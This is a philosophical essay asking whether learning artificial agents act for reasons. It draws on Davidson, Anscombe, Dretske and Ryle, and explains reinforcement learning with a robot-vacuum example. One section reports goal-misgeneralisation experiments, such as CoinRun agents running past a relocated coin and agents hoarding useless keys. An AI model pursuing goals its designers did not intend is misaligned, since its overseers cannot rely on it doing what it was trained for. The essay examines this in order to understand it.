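# Can artificial agents that learn act for reasons?

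## What acting for a reason means and how artificial agents learn

People often act for reasons. For example, someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, and will say so if asked. What acting for a reason involves is a central question in the philosophy of action, and philosophers have answered it mostly with adult humans in mind. Some machines now learn their behaviour from experience, without a programmer's instruction for each situation, and philosophers disagree about whether these machines ever act for reasons.

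Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a sensor that measures how damp the floor ahead is. When new, it drives onto wet kitchen tiles as readily as onto carpet. Each time its wheels slip, a program lowers a stored score for driving on when the sensor detects damp. After some weeks, the vacuum turns away at the kitchen door whenever someone has just mopped, although no engineer wrote a rule about wet floors.

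An observer might make three claims about the vacuum's turn. The first is that something explains it. This is plainly true, since the damp reading and the lowered score produce the turn, but something also explains a stone's rolling downhill. The second is that the turn serves a purpose, which seems right because it keeps the machine from getting stuck. Sweating also serves a purpose, though, and nobody sweats for a reason in the way that people take umbrellas for a reason. The third claim, which is the one that matters here, is that the vacuum turns away for a reason, namely that the floor is wet. This is true only if the vacuum acts in light of the wetness. It isn't enough for the wetness to be one of the causes of the turn. Because "it turned because the floor was wet" can express any of the three claims, it is easy to move from the weaker two to the third without noticing.

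### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" is ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sorts its uses by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a patient has swallowed poison, that fact is a normative reason for the paramedics to give an antidote. A "reason why", or explanatory reason, is anything that explains behaviour, whether or not the agent took account of it. A "reason for which", or motivating reason, is the consideration in the light of which the agent acts.

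All three kinds of reason differ in Shakespeare's Othello. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so there is no normative reason for the killing. The reason for which he kills her is that she has been unfaithful, which is false. Most philosophers hold that only what is actually the case can explain anything. If so, the reason why he kills her is that he believes she has been unfaithful, not that she has been. His jealousy is another reason why, but he does not count it as a point in favour of killing her.

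Some philosophers prefer to say that Othello has only an apparent reason, because they think a falsehood cannot be a reason. The choice of words matters little here, and the same kind of case can arise for the vacuum. If a smear on the sensor makes the vacuum turn away from a dry floor, the turn is due to the false reading rather than to a wet floor. Those who think the vacuum acts for reasons will want to say that, like Othello, it acted on a false consideration, while those who doubt it will say only that a sensor failed.

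The dispute over whether the reasons for which someone acts are mental states has more bearing on machines. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers thought they were, and would have cited Othello's believing what he does as an example. Jonathan Dancy argued against this that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a reason for which someone acts must be the sort of thing that could also count in favour of the action. The rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella, and the rain is not a mental state. On his view, the reason for which someone acts is what the person believes, and the believing is at most a reason why they act. If Dancy is right, an engineer who opens up the vacuum and finds the internal state that makes it turn has found a reason why it turns. To find a reason for which it turns, the engineer would also need to show that the state is about the wet floor, and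 that the wet floor guides the machine as a point in favour of turning.

Humans do not always pass this test either. In experiments from the 1970s that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people chose among identical items. They tended to take the one on the right, and when asked to justify the choice, they cited some superior feature of it. The item's position was a reason why they chose it, but not a reason for which they chose it. They may still have chosen for the reason they gave, if the position made the item look better to them.

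### Davidson: a belief and a desire as causes

Donald Davidson gave the most influential account of acting for a reason in a 1963 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that a pair of mental states explains an action. One is a "pro attitude", which covers wanting, valuing and anything else that inclines the agent towards actions of some kind. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it, but did not go for that reason. Both pairs make sense of the trip, but Davidson argued that the haircut pair is the one that explains it, because it caused Larry to go. The pair must therefore both make sense of the action from the agent's point of view and cause it.

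Davidson himself raised a problem case for this view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's want and belief would make sense of letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right states cause the right movement in the wrong way. According to Bill Brewer, the problem is that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant. The climber's grip loosens because the thought frightens him, and the fact that letting go would serve his wish plays no part in the slip.

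The causal chain can also go wrong between the action and its result. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who is the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew is doing something on purpose, since he is driving the car. But he does not kill his uncle intentionally, even though he intended to kill him and was driving there because of that intention.

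Davidson's followers have tried to say what counts as causing an action in the right way. Some answers appeal to how sensitive the movement is to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would reach for the latch if he noticed that a safety catch held the rope to his belt. A climber whose hand opened from fright would make no such adjustments. Harry Frankfurt proposed a related solution, that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, not what came before it. No solution is generally accepted, but sensitivity is still a useful idea because an experimenter can test a machine for it. One can tilt the floor, block the usual way round or dry half the tiles, and see whether the vacuum adjusts its turn accordingly.

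Passing such tests would not be enough for Davidson, since a belief and a pro attitude must also cause the action. Whether a machine can have these depends on what having them requires. Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to artificial systems. Most defenders of the causal account also require internal states that really represent how things are and what the agent is after, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have those. Davidson went further and held that only a creature with language has such attitudes. Even a much less demanding account can exclude the vacuum. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues describe a minimal kind of agency that requires no mental representation.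 They attribute it to bacteria but not to artificial systems, because they require, among other things, that an agent keep itself in existence through its own metabolism.

### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957) starts from a different point in *Intention*. She holds that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer, if there is one, gives a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes the cases in which the question does not apply. It does not apply if the agent did not know that he was doing the thing. A man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, believing it is weed killer, can say why he is spraying the lawn, but not why he is spraying grass killer on it. It does not apply if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk the body sometimes makes as someone falls asleep. And it does not apply if the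 only answer is a piece of evidence or a mere cause, as when someone knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled him.

Anscombe holds that the question "Why?" still applies to an action when the answer is "For no particular reason", just as the question of how much money one has in one's pocket still applies when the answer is "none". Singh concludes that for Anscombe one can act intentionally without acting for a reason. According to the encyclopedia's entry on agency, she treats acting intentionally and acting for a reason as the same thing. Singh's reading fits her remark better, and it leaves room for behaviour that an agent directs but does for no reason, which is a useful category in thinking about machines.

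When someone acts for reasons, the answers to the question "Why?" form a series. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water supply, and he is filling the supply with poisoned water to kill the people who live there. Each answer redescribes the same activity in terms of its purpose, and the man is acting intentionally under each description that he would recognise as his. On Singh's reconstruction, the man's understanding of what he is doing gives the activity this order of means and ends, and is not a separate cause that produces the activity.

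Anscombe rejects the causal account outright. Of deviant cases such as the climber's, she wrote that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'", because even after finding the connection, one could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. Sarah Paul has argued that Anscombe's own view also has a deviance problem. Anscombe's view also implies that nobody can be ignorant of the reason for which he acts, which many philosophers find hard to accept. For Anscombe, a motive that only a psychoanalyst could bring to light would be at most a cause.

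The vacuum's inability to answer "Why?" does not by itself show that it doesn't act for reasons, because a cat cannot answer either, and *Intention* has a section on intention in animals. It is harder to establish whether the vacuum does one thing in order to do another, or whether an onlooker merely describes it that way.

### How a reinforcement learner works

The vacuum in the example uses reinforcement learning. It learns which actions to take from the numerical rewards that follow them, in an environment that its actions change. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* introduces the framework for philosophers. An agent selects actions, and its environment is everything outside it that it interacts with but cannot arbitrarily change. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* depicts the process as a chain in which the agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and enters the next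 state, then takes another action, and so on. For the vacuum, a state might consist of its position and the damp reading, an action might be driving on or turning, and the reward might be one point for cleaning a patch and minus ten for slipping.

These are technical terms, and using them does not show that a system acts for reasons. An "agent" is whatever selects the actions, and "actions" are any decisions the designer wants the system to learn. When the learner is a machine, the researcher also chooses the reward and uses it to specify what the machine should achieve.

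The policy is the rule by which the agent's current state determines its action, or the probabilities of its actions. Learning changes the policy so as to increase the total reward over time. For that the learner needs more than the reward of the moment, and most methods have it estimate values. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

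value = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how steeply future rewards are discounted. The value of an action in a state is defined in the same way. Haas uses coffee to illustrate the difference between value and reward. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding, but it has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is.

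One common way of learning such values is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects each estimate by the next one without waiting for the final outcome. A forecaster who on Monday gives a 90 per cent chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60 per cent, can already lower the Monday estimate; there is no need to wait for Saturday. As a formula:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of what comes next − old estimate)

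The number α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the vacuum's run ends when it slips, so no later rewards follow. The first slip moves the estimate for driving on over a damp floor from 0 to −5. A second slip moves it to −7.5, a third to −8.75, and further slips bring it closer to −10. If turning away earns a point for a patch of clean hallway, the estimate for turning away soon rises above zero, and a policy that picks the action with the higher estimate will turn the vacuum round at the door.

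In this calculation, the vacuum compares the numbers for its options and takes the option with the larger number, without predicting that it will slip. Other learners build a model of their environment and choose by predicting the outcomes of their actions, which is called model-based control, but a reinforcement learner can choose without one.

In larger systems, a neural network encodes the policy and the estimates. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an algorithm changes during training in response to rewards or errors. Developers then commonly freeze the weights before putting the system to use, so that nothing it encounters in use will change them. A vacuum with frozen weights would still respond to its circumstances, turning away from damp tiles and driving over dry ones, but it would not learn from them. If its owner fitted better wheels that made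 damp tiles harmless, it would continue to avoid them.

### Supervised learning and language model agents

In supervised learning, the system learns from examples that each come with the correct output. A developer could train a vacuum this way on recordings of a person steering it by remote control, which pair each sensor reading with what the person did. The training algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. A reward carries less information, because it only scores what the agent did and doesn't show what would have been better. But a reinforcement learner's actions affect which situations it meets next, and it experiences their results. The two methods can also be combined. The system that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go learned first from records of human games, and then by reinforcement in games against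 itself. The difference between the methods matters for the question about reasons because a vacuum trained on recordings could turn away at the same door, on the same evenings, as one that learned by slipping, without ever having slipped itself.

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict how passages of existing writing continue, using the actual continuation as the correct answer. They usually train it further on examples of good responses and by reinforcement. A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Given the task of repairing a faulty program, it may write a command that opens a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text that the model has before it. The model then writes a change, has the tests run, reads that two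 still fail, and tries something else. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout the task, but the text changes at each step, so the failed tests can still alter what the model does next. Unlike the vacuum, a language model agent can also answer when someone asks it "Why?", though its answer may not give the reason for which it acted.

### The question

An artificial agent may respond to a circumstance in a way that serves a purpose, and the circumstance may help explain the response. What else must be true for the circumstance to be the agent's reason for responding that way?

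Learning may be what turns a response into something that an agent does for a reason. The vacuum's past slips are what Fred Dretske called a structuring cause, because they explain why a damp reading makes it turn at all. Today's reading is only the triggering cause, which sets off the turn. Another candidate is adaptation to context, which a system with frozen weights can have while it learns nothing. It may also be that neither is enough and the agent needs some further capacity. For example, it might need to predict what its actions will bring about, or to meet what philosophers call the taking condition, on which an agent acts for a reason only if it takes that reason to count in favour of the action.

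## Schematic and non-schematic behaviour

Someone who doubts that the vacuum acts for a reason may say that it is only running a scheme. Others would call its behaviour stereotyped, hard-wired or reflex-like. None of these terms has a fixed technical meaning, but a workable definition is that behaviour is schematic if it follows a set pattern when triggered, regardless of the consequences. In the knee jerk, for example, the leg kicks when a doctor taps the tendon, and it would kick again at the next tap even if the last kick had hurt the patient's foot.

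Most cases are less clear than the knee jerk, and four tests help to sort them. A system passes the input test if its response varies with what it senses, as it does for both a thermostat and the vacuum. It passes the history test if the same input can produce a different response because of what happened earlier. It passes the results test if its response to a situation changes once that response has turned out well or badly. A thermostat with a broken heater fails this test, because it calls for heat at every low reading however often the room stays cold. A system passes the novelty test if it responds suitably in circumstances that neither its training nor its designers provided for.

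The tests run roughly from easiest to hardest to pass by simple means. Anything that passes the results test also passes the history test, since the results of past actions are part of the past. But the vacuum with frozen weights and better wheels might cope well in a house unlike any it trained in and still avoid damp tiles needlessly, so it would pass the novelty test and fail the results test. Psychologists also use the devaluation test, which is similar to the results test but stricter. They make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal still works for it.

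### The Sphex wasp

The best-known example of schematic behaviour is that of the digger wasp Sphex. In the version that Wooldridge, an engineer, published in 1963, the female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in again. Wooldridge says this once happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Dennett used it to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

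Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found much weaker evidence than the retellings suggest. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But when he tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham, working with an American species, moved a wasp's prey four times, and on the fifth trial she took it in without going inside first. Wooldridge repeated only Fabre's result, although the book from which he seems to have taken the story describes both Fabre's and the Peckhams' in a single paragraph.

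The most careful study that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. She thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In another species, Walter Teschner observed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so for them the visit isn't a pointless check.

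So the wasps that kept repeating failed the results test, at least within the experiment, and the wasps that broke out appear to have passed it. Even the repeaters may be flexible in other ways. Wasps of a related species, which the ethologist Baerends studied in the 1930s and 1940s, could also get stuck in the loop, for up to twenty rounds. But each of these wasps looks after several nests at once, and after one morning visit to a nest, she adjusts how many caterpillars she brings there that day and even the next. The term "schematic" is therefore better applied to a piece of behaviour than to a whole animal or machine.

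Keijzer also suggests that the story has lasted because people seem to stop seeing something as an agent when they find that they can control it completely, as the experimenter seems to control the wasp. If he is right, we should treat intuitions about artificial agents with some care, since engineers can restart them, copy them and feed them the same input a thousand times. Engineers could have this control whether or not the agents act for reasons.

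### Ryle on habit and skill

Gilbert Ryle drew a related contrast between habits and skills in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply to machines in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. Habits, such as reciting the alphabet or tying shoelaces, come from drill, which imposes repetition. Skills, or intelligent capacities, such as mountaineering or constructing an argument, come from training, which includes drill but also develops the pupil's judgement through criticism and example. Ryle wrote that in a habit "one performance is the replica of its predecessors", whereas a skilled performer changes each performance in the light of earlier ones and "is still learning".

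According to Kasirzadeh and McGeer, a chess program that follows hand-written rules has neither habits nor skills. Its ability to play is more like the fragility of a glass, because it will not change its strategy however often an opponent beats it in the same way. Reinforcement learners acquire their abilities through feedback, but these abilities differ from human ones in four respects. People learn in varied settings from teachers who anticipate their mistakes, whereas it can be hard to find out which features of its training data a machine has learned. A trained network does not get worse without practice, as a pianist does. It also never tires, though a small change in conditions that no person would notice may disrupt its performance. Finally, a driver adapts to a strange car or to the other side of the road with little practice, while even advanced learning systems often need further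 training. For these reasons, Kasirzadeh and McGeer call the abilities of such systems "blended", a third type beside habit and skill.

A robot vacuum with frozen weights shows this blend of skill and habit. It acquired its behaviour through feedback, as a skill requires, but that behaviour is now even more rigid than a person's habit. Ryle's description seems too strict here, because it implies that the vacuum has no skills once it stops learning. A climber who had lost the ability to learn could still find a good route up an unfamiliar cliff, and it would be odd to call this a habit.

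Ryle had another criterion that is closer to the question about reasons: "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether reinforcement learners could do this. A system may learn to play a game better without understanding why one strategy works better than another, though they find it plausible that increasing sensitivity to circumstances gradually becomes responsiveness to reasons. One difficulty is that they define practice as intentional, so describing a learner's trial and error as practice assumes part of what needs to be shown.

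### Counting machines

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster (2003) distinguished trivial from non-trivial machines, a distinction that requires no judgement about intelligence. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a machine that adds two always turns 5 into 7. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that its operations can change, so the same input may produce a different output next time.

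Suppose a simple vacuum has two possible inputs, dry and damp, and two possible outputs, drive on and turn. There are then four trivial machines: one always drives on, one always turns, one turns only when the floor is damp, and one turns only when it is dry. The first two fail even the input test, because their output doesn't depend on the floor.

If the vacuum also has two internal states, say "calm" and "wary", it can be in four situations, because either input can arrive in either state. The designer chooses one of two outputs for each situation, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible output tables. The designer also chooses which state comes next, which gives another 16 tables, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible machines. Von Foerster's formula counts only the output tables, so it gives 16. Some of the 256 machines behave alike, because a machine can have two states without using them, but the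 number of possibilities still grows quickly.

Von Foerster tells a story about a box that his colleague W. Ross Ashby built, with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby asked his graduate students to find out how it worked, and at six the next morning they were still filling in tables. In the story the number of possible machines is 10¹²⁶. Counting tables as above gives far fewer, 4¹⁶ × 4¹⁶ or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but checking them one by one at a million a second would still take more than half a million years.

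Such complicated dependence on the past does not show that a system's behaviour is non-schematic, because very simple devices can also depend on their past. The vacuum's power button, for example, is a toggle switch. One press turns the machine on, and the next press, which is exactly the same input, turns it off. The switch passes the history test with only two states and one rule, but it fails the results test because it would keep alternating even if the motor had burnt out. It also needs no special components, since, as *Mind and Machine* points out, non-trivial machines can consist of trivial ones joined together. The toggle can be built from a part that always reverses its input, if each press feeds the part's last output back into it.

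### Random generators and giant tables

Like dependence on history, variety is a poor sign of non-schematic behaviour. If the vacuum turned left or right at random at each doorway, it would never get stuck in a loop for long, but it would be as likely to change course after a success as after a failure. Similarly, a wasp that drags her cricket straight in on the fifth trial might just skip the inspection now and then. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare her with wasps whose crickets nobody had moved.

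Randomness can still be a useful part of an agent. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes an agent whose memory supplies partly random simulations of situations it might get into, and these influence what it does. Such an agent is neither hard-wired nor a mere random generator because of how it uses the simulations, not because they are partly random.

A giant look-up table, of the kind Ned Block made well known in the philosophy of mind, is a harder case. If the vacuum's sensor gives one of ten readings at each step, a designer with unlimited time could list every possible sequence of up to twenty readings and write beside each the move a sensible cleaner would make. There are 10²⁰ sequences of length twenty alone. The machine would then look up the sequence of readings so far and make the move beside it.

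This machine passes every test an experimenter could apply from outside, as long as its entries last. Its moves vary with the input and the past. If driving on has led to slipping, and the slips affect the readings, the sequence of readings is different and so is the entry. The machine even copes in a house no vacuum has entered before, because the designer has written an entry for that too. Yet each entry is as fixed as a reflex, and the designer weighed all the circumstances in advance. Two machines can therefore behave identically while only one of them works anything out when it acts.

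The novelty test has some practical force because nobody could build such a table for a task of realistic size. If a network does well in far more situations than it could store one by one, it must be using something the situations have in common rather than looking them up. The test cannot show what that common feature is, or whether it is the one the designers had in mind.

### Devices and agents

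Dennett would regard the inner workings as less important here. He calls predicting a system by its beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and predicting it from its physical constitution the physical stance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this distinction into a calculation. They compare how probable the observed behaviour is if the system is described as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which does what best serves some goal.

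For the device description, one takes many possible input-output mappings, works out how probable each makes the observed moves, and averages the results. For the agent description, one does the same with many possible goals, assuming that an agent usually but not always takes a best step towards its goal. If both descriptions start out equally credible, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of agent = A / (A + D)

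Here A is the average for agents and D the average for devices. If the moves are nine times as probable on the agent description as on the device description, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In their set-up, a device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (more than 10¹⁴) different tables. An agent knows the layout of the grid and has one of the four balloons as its goal. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and computed each path's probability under both descriptions. The ratios below follow from the figures they report.

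| Path of the triangle | Better description | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | over 30 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes course for another | Agent, if agents may change goals | over 100 trillion |
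| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 |

Most of these results are what one would expect. A clumsy route to a balloon still counts as goal-directed, and following a wall does not, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". But the last two rows show how much the results depend on the observer's hypotheses. The random path is classified as a device's with probability 0.92 only because there was no third option, and neither description fits it well. The path that changes course is also classified as a device's when the observer assumes that agents never change goals.

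The comparison is also limited because the agents in this experiment know their position on the whole grid, while the devices are sensitive only to the next cell. A table listing the best move for every position would lead the triangle to the magenta balloon just as directly, and it would be a device in the ordinary sense of the word. Orseau and colleagues accept that the intentional stance can suit a purely reactive system. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A thermostat, by contrast, is about equally easy to describe either way.

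A high probability of agency means only that a goal summarises the behaviour well. It doesn't show that the system represents the goal internally or acts in light of any consideration, since the giant look-up table would also get a high score. On Dennett's view, though, there may be nothing more to find out than how well a goal summarises the behaviour.

### When learning produces a scheme

A system that learned its behaviour can still be running a scheme. The clearest evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced for testing trained agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

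In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place against the right-hand wall, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

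The agents still collected many coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. One could not tell from the success rate alone that the agent was not going for the coin.

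Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had instead learned to run to the wall, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates the value of each state during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. So the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to rate the wall highly, but neither had learned about the coin.

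The coin is part of the reason why the agent runs right, because during training running right was rewarded only when it led to a coin. But the coin is not the reason for which the agent runs right, since moving it hardly affects the running. Someone who has always found milk at the back of the supermarket may also head for the back of an unfamiliar one. But unlike the agent, the shopper will look elsewhere if there is no milk there, and will certainly stop if they pass milk in the second aisle.

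Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues produced similar behaviour. In one, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its on-screen inventory. Language models can behave similarly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetical expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. Gopher asked a redundant question even when an expression contained no unknowns.

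This behaviour may not all be schematic. The CoinRun agent handles obstacles in levels it has never seen, so in that respect it passes the novelty test. Langosco and colleagues applied the device-agent comparison to a small grid world, where the calculation is feasible. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's former location, but 0.0674 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Having the wrong goal is thus different from having no goal. Othello acts for a reason although he is badly mistaken, and these results leave open the possibility that a machine pursuing something its designers did not intend does so for a reason of its own.

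More varied experience helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere. In both cases the designers had broken the link between the coin and the far end, so running right no longer earned as much as going for the coin.

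Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how orderly such learned goals are by training 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one kind and then another. Each agent then had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of cases. The choices were therefore orderly, whereas they should have been erratic if the agents had merely repeated old routines.

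These preferences also depended on what the agents had learned earlier. An agent that had learned to find one object and then another kept some of its attraction to features of the first, even when the second did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. The feature an agent comes to prefer therefore seems to depend on details of its training and its network.

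A memorised route could not produce orderly preferences among new objects, and such preferences make it reasonable to speak of goals in a thin sense. But a fixed attraction to crosses, like a moth's attraction to light, would produce equally orderly scores. The attraction would count against a scheme only if it weakened when reaching crosses stopped being worthwhile.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with roughly this kind of check. The agents propose their own targets, and a separate estimator can reject a target that is bad or out of reach. The paper argues that this reduces goal misgeneralisation, but it bases the argument on how the parts fit together, not on a measurement on CoinRun. The CoinRun agent has no such check. Its critic shapes the policy during training but plays no part in choosing moves afterwards, and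 it had overvalued the wall in any case.

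## Dretske's argument that learning turns information into reasons

The CoinRun agents learned their behaviour, yet they kept running to the right when the coin was somewhere else. But learning does matter to acting for reasons, according to the American philosopher Fred Dretske. He argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can make the information a system carries part of the explanation of what the system does, and he defended this claim in later papers.

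### Information that makes no difference

Like Davidson, Dretske held that reasons cause behaviour. But a state can carry information and cause a movement without the information affecting the movement. His example was a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else.

The vacuum raises the same problem. When its sensor is over a wet tile, an electrical state inside it carries the information that the floor is wet, and that state makes the vacuum turn. But the circuits respond to the voltage, and they would respond the same way if a loose wire produced it. *It Is What You Think* describes a similar worry about people. If our behaviour comes from computation over internal representations, only the intrinsic features of those representations seem to cause it, not what they are about.

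Dretske thought of information as something objective that exists whether or not anyone reads it. A state S carries the information that F if, given the background conditions k:

P(F | S, k) = 1 and P(F | k) < 1

So F must be certain given the state, but not certain without it. While the vacuum's sensor is clean and working, the damp state occurs only over wet floors, and floors are not always wet, so the state carries the information that the floor is wet. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same sense, but nobody thinks trees have reasons. Dretske wanted to know what else is needed for information to govern behaviour. In a 1999 paper that Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*, he wrote that "the thinking must explain the doing".

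### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's solution relies on his distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which he illustrates with a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume.

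Dretske combined this distinction with an unusual view of behaviour. A person's arm can rise without the person raising it, as when a doctor lifts it. On Dretske's view, raising one's arm is the whole process in which an internal state causes the arm to rise. Asking why someone raised an arm therefore means asking why that state causes that movement, which is a question about structuring causes. A physiologist can explain the movement by the nerve impulses that trigger it, while reasons explain why those impulses lead to this movement and not to another.

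### The bird and the red pellets

For a piece of behaviour to count as an action on this account, it must meet three conditions, which Butlin (2022) sets out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

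Suppose a bird explores by pecking at all sorts of things. Whenever a red pellet is in view, its visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, and pecking at gravel does not, so a connection forms between the state and pecking. The bird comes to eat red pellets selectively. The correlation between the state and red pellets helped to form the connection, because if the state had come and gone at random, pecking in that state would have brought food no more often than pecking at any other time.

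Dretske held that the state then has the function of indicating red pellets, and that this function makes it a representation of them. Unlike a state that merely carries information, a representation can be wrong. If someone scatters red beads, the bird may peck at them because its visual state misrepresents them as pellets. Dretske was willing to call such a state a belief. He treated desire as the tendency to form the connection when the behaviour leads to a particular result, here the taste of food.

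An engineer could check whether the vacuum meets the third condition by fitting a faulty sensor that reports damp at random. With a working sensor, driving on earns −10 points when the reading is damp and 1 point when it is dry. If one patch in five is wet, driving on with the faulty sensor earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 points whatever the reading, leaving later rewards aside. The vacuum may learn to turn away everywhere, but it will not learn to turn away from damp readings in particular. So the correlation between damp readings and wet floors is part of why the connection exists in the original vacuum.

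The definition of information also gives a sensible result for CoinRun. The coin was always to the right during training, so the probability that it was there was already 1, and no internal state could carry the information that it was there. On Dretske's account, the agent's reason for running right is therefore not that the coin is there, which fits its indifference to a coin in plain view.

### The thermostat and the scarlet gilia

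A thermostat meets the first condition, since its internal state correlates with the temperature. The correlation even helps to explain why that state turns on the heater, because the designer chose the part for that purpose. But the thermostat did not learn the connection between its state and the heater. The designer used the correlation to build that connection in.

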